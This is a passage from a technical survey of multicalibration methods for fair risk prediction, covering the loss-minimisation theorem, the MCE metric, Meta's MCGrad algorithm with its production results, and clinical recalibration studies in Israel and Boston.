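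Good settings were hard to find. The best version of the game-based method used at least 15 different configurations across 30 experiments on tabular data, and trying all the settings for one model took an hour or two with 100,000 cases. In 2024, Detommaso and co-authors used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence estimates. They also found that the standard algorithm overfits, and added rules for stopping it early.

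Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a standard calibration method first and then checking calibration within each group. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports a result consistent with this advice, for a model that a New York hospital system was using to predict malnutrition. Logistic recalibration, which fits one curve for all patients, improved the model's calibration both overall and across subgroups.

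These results are best supported for short lists of simple groups. Hansen and colleagues repeated the experiments on tabular data, using a second list of groups, and reached similar conclusions, but both lists consisted of groups a person might write down. We can't tell from these experiments how ordinary training performs on the much richer collections for which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration.

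### When minimising the loss is enough

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary training can in principle handle rich collections too. Suppose a network $f$ with $n$ nodes has an error on a group that a smaller network $c$ with $k$ nodes can identify from the record and the prediction. Write the size of the error as

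$$\gamma = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\,]\,\big|.$$

Adding a suitable multiple of $c$ to the predictions reduces the squared loss by at least $\gamma^2$, as in the patching algorithm. The corrected predictor is also a neural network, with $k + 2$ more nodes. So if $\gamma$ is large, a slightly larger network could achieve a clearly lower loss.

For most sizes this is impossible. The lowest achievable loss is never above 1, and it never rises as networks grow. It can therefore fall by more than $\alpha$ over the next $k + 2$ nodes for at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$. For every other $n$, a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its size satisfies

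$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}.$$

With $k = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and a permitted error of $\gamma = 0.1$, at most 10,200 network sizes are unlucky, or about 1 percent of the sizes up to a million nodes. But this error is relative to the whole population, so keeping the average error below 0.1 in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of the population requires $\gamma = 0.005$. About 4 million sizes could then be unlucky, so the bound gives no guarantee for any particular network with fewer than about 4 million nodes.

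One can avoid unlucky network sizes by choosing the size during training, with a penalty of $1/N$ per node added to the loss. Adding $k + 2$ nodes to the chosen network cannot lower the penalized loss, so no correction of that size can reduce the original loss by more than $(k+2)/N$.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a training method that finds nearly the best network of a given size. It does not show that any particular method, such as the commonly used gradient descent, can do this. It also relies on neural networks being flexible enough that a larger network can include corrections to a smaller one's predictions. Logistic regression lacks this flexibility, and the logistic regression model with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated over the whole population.

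The experiments only partly agree with the theorem. Small networks trained on tabular data had few errors that multicalibration could correct, but larger networks trained on text and images had more. One possible reason is that large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so errors that appear only in new cases don't affect the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness requires no extra work, since even a perfectly trained network can't protect a group whose members can't be identified from the record.

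### Noise in small groups

Chance alone can produce a worst-group error of 0.1 when the group is small. If 100 people are spread evenly over ten bins of predictions, the expected ECE is about 0.1 even when every predicted probability is exactly right. For 10,000 people, it is about 0.01. In the health survey, the smallest permitted group would have about 55 members, and only some of them would be in the test data, so much of the remaining error of the well-calibrated models may be noise.

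The measure that Guy and colleagues proposed, usually called the multicalibration error (MCE), reduces this problem by adding up signed errors. Sort a group's $n$ members by their predictions $p_1 \leq \dots \leq p_n$, and find the run of consecutive members whose errors have the largest total:

$$\mathrm{ECCE} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{i \leq j}\Big|\sum_{k=i}^{j}(y_k - p_k)\Big|, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

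This estimated cumulative calibration error (ECCE) requires no bins. For a large, perfectly calibrated group, the ECCE divided by $\sigma$, the typical size of the random error in the group's outcome rate, is about 1.6 on average. MCE is the largest of these ratios across all the groups. An ECCE of 0.07 is no evidence of miscalibration in a group of 100 people with predictions near 0.3, where $\sigma$ is 0.046, but it would be strong evidence in a group of 10,000, where $\sigma$ is only 0.0046.

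MCE measures how strong the evidence of an error is, not how much harm the error does. If the predictions for a million people are all too low by 0.005, the ratio is about 11. If the predictions for 100 people are all too low by 0.2, the ratio is only about 4. MCE would therefore reflect the first group, even though each person's error in the second is 40 times as large.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports both a population-weighted error and MaxECE, the largest binned ECE within any group. MaxECE does not weight groups by size, but it brings back the noise that weighting reduces. All these measures also require a list of groups to check, because finding the worst group in a rich collection can be computationally intractable, as Okoroafor proved.

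### Letting decision trees find the groups

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm built by researchers at Meta, who found that engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection. Users of MCGrad list only features, such as age and country, and the algorithm looks for combinations of them for which predictions are badly calibrated.

It does this with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm repeats four steps:

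1. Add each person's current prediction to the record as an extra feature.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outcomes, and add their output to the log-odds of the current prediction, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Multiply the new log-odds by a constant, usually close to 1, that minimises the loss.
4. Stop if the loss on a separate set of cases has not fallen. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the new predictions.

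The extra feature allows a tree to pick out, for example, people over 65 in Canada whose current prediction is between 0.2 and 0.3. This is a slice of a group, so the trees can find and correct the same errors as patching without a list of groups. If the trees in round $t$ fit the data as well as possible, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,h(x, p_{t-1}(x))\,(y - p_t(x))\,] = 0$$

for every tree $h$ of the permitted kind. This is not yet multicalibration, because the trees use the old predictions $p_{t-1}$ to form the slices but correct the new predictions $p_t$. Repeating the steps solves the problem if the predictions settle down, since the old and new predictions are then the same.

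Repeated rounds can also overfit. Among people with very low predictions, a tree can easily isolate a group in which nobody had the outcome and reduce their predictions almost to zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the people in each leaf of a tree to be at least 20. A leaf needs about 2,000 people to meet this requirement if their predictions are all 0.01, or about 20,000 if they are all 0.001.

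Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million records. The starting model was always a logistic regression. They measured MCE on a large set of automatically generated groups and on the short lists that Hansen and colleagues had used:

| Method | Average reduction in MCE, generated groups | Average reduction in MCE, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
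| Shallow boosted trees, with groups supplied | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Patching | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 data sets for the generated groups and on five for the listed groups. The second and fourth methods received the lists, so they had an advantage on the listed groups. MCGrad sometimes ran for more than 20 rounds, and stopping after the first round more than doubled its MCE on six data sets. It was also the fastest of the multicalibration methods with 1,000 groups, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 for the shallow trees and 5,019 for patching.

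Some of this improvement may have little to do with multicalibration. Logistic regression is a simple model, and MCGrad can add thousands of trees to it. The logistic loss fell by 10.4 percent on average, so the corrected model predicted better overall. The baselines did not include an ordinary boosted-tree model of similar size, which might have removed many of the same errors.

The results also depended on the amount of data. MCGrad reduced MCE by 93 percent on one of the two largest data sets, but by only 4 percent on 30,000 credit card records and 2.8 percent on the health survey. This reduces the apparent conflict with Hansen and colleagues, because their largest table had fewer than 200,000 records and they also saw little improvement on the credit card and health survey data.

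### Hundreds of models at Meta

Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. On one of its platforms, engineers ran online experiments that compared 27 existing models with versions corrected by MCGrad. The existing models were boosted trees calibrated with Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve for everyone. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models, and it replaced the existing model in those 24 cases. These baselines are stronger than logistic regression, so the improvement did not come just from adding trees to a simple model.

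On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared the test results of production models with and without MCGrad in two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 120 | 65 |
| Logistic loss improved | 88.7% of models | 80.3% of models |
| ECE improved | 86% of models | 86% of models |
| Median change in logistic loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
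| Change in ECE at the 90th percentile | +8% | +26% |

The last row means that ECE rose by at least 8 percent for a tenth of the models in the first period, and by at least 26 percent for a tenth in the second. MCGrad's stopping rule should prevent most harm, since it can leave the original model unchanged, but it works only if the separate cases resemble those the model will be used on. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced most to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing on different populations.

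Seven of the paper's eight authors had positions at Meta, so the company was evaluating its own system. A more important limitation for fairness is that the production results describe performance over all cases, not errors within groups. They are good evidence that looking for errors in subgroups can improve a commercial model, but we can't tell from them whether any disadvantaged group received better predictions.

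### Patients in Israel and Boston

In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) examined two widely used scores, one for cardiovascular disease and one for bone fractures, each on more than a million Israeli patients. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

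The researchers then applied an adapted version of the patching algorithm and compared each subgroup's average prediction with its outcome rate. The variance of this comparison across subgroups fell by 98.8 percent for the cardiovascular score and 94.3 percent for the fracture score, which means the standard deviation fell by about 89 and 76 percent.

These improvements are much larger than those in most of Hansen and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be that other researchers had developed the scores on other populations. Noise was also less of a problem because the subgroups were large. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of such studies, reports that each had at least 5,000 members, and that the test patients were separate from those used for recalibration but came from the same health organisation, Clalit.

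Clalit had already used a similar method at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had no patient records from which to learn who was likely to die. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) first trained boosted trees to predict severe respiratory infections and sepsis among Clalit's members. They then adjusted published Chinese death rates by age and sex for the Israeli population. Finally, they shifted the predictions until each group's average was within one percentage point of its adjusted rate, which is multiaccuracy rather than multicalibration.

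Clalit began using the predictions in mid-March 2020, and doctors' offices telephoned members whose predicted risk of death was 10 percent or more. The researchers later checked the model on 4,179 infected patients, of whom 143 had died. They compared it with the criteria for high risk published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the United States:

| Rule | Patients rated high risk | Share of deaths among them |
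|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of at least 5% | 15% | 88% |
| CDC criteria | 40% | 98% |

The CDC criteria identified about 14 more of the patients who died, but rated roughly 1,000 more patients as high risk. The original infection model's predictions were too low, and recalibration brought them much closer to the actual death rates. But the study provides little evidence about fairness to small groups, because the researchers corrected only for age and sex. They had planned to include chronic illnesses, but doubted the quality of the published data.

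Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested whether it is enough to correct race, ethnicity and gender separately. They predicted which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit, and measured the average ECE over groups defined by combinations of these traits:

| Hospital | Visits | No correction | Separate traits | Combined traits |
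|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 160,016 | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's | 22,222 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Correcting the combinations helped more at both hospitals, as expected from the four-cell example. It hardly changed how well the models ranked patients by risk. The remaining errors were far above the algorithm's tolerance of 0.01. Some of that error is probably noise, since American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only 28 of the visits to Boston Children's, and the researchers tested on half of all visits.

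### Carrying predictions to new populations

A hospital that buys a risk model usually has different patients from the hospital that developed it. Multiaccuracy can help if the two populations differ only in how common each kind of patient is. Let $w(x)$ be the number of times more common the record $x$ is at the new hospital than at the old one. If people with the same record have the same risk at both, then

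$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,y - p(x)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(y - p(x))\,].$$

The right-hand side is zero if the predictor is multiaccurate for $w$. For example, suppose 20 percent of the old hospital's patients and 50 percent of the new one's are over 65, and the two hospitals' patients are alike within each age group. Then $w$ is 2.5 for older patients and 0.625 for younger ones. A predictor with the right average in both age groups at the old hospital will also have the right average at the new one, without any data from there. Michael Kim and co-authors called this property universal adaptability in 2022. The developers don't need to know $w$ in advance, as long as $C$ contains it or a close approximation.

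Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested multiaccuracy on medical records. They corrected models for subgroups defined by combinations of traits such as age, gender and socioeconomic status, then applied the models to different populations. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other the effects of migration. On average, in the new populations, the correction reduced the error in subgroups' average predictions by 71.8 percent and the variance of these errors by 70.7 percent.

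The formula no longer holds if the risk changes for people with the same record. If a new treatment halves the death rate in every group, the predictions of a perfectly multicalibrated predictor will become twice as high as they should be for everybody. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make a model's predictions worse under such changes.
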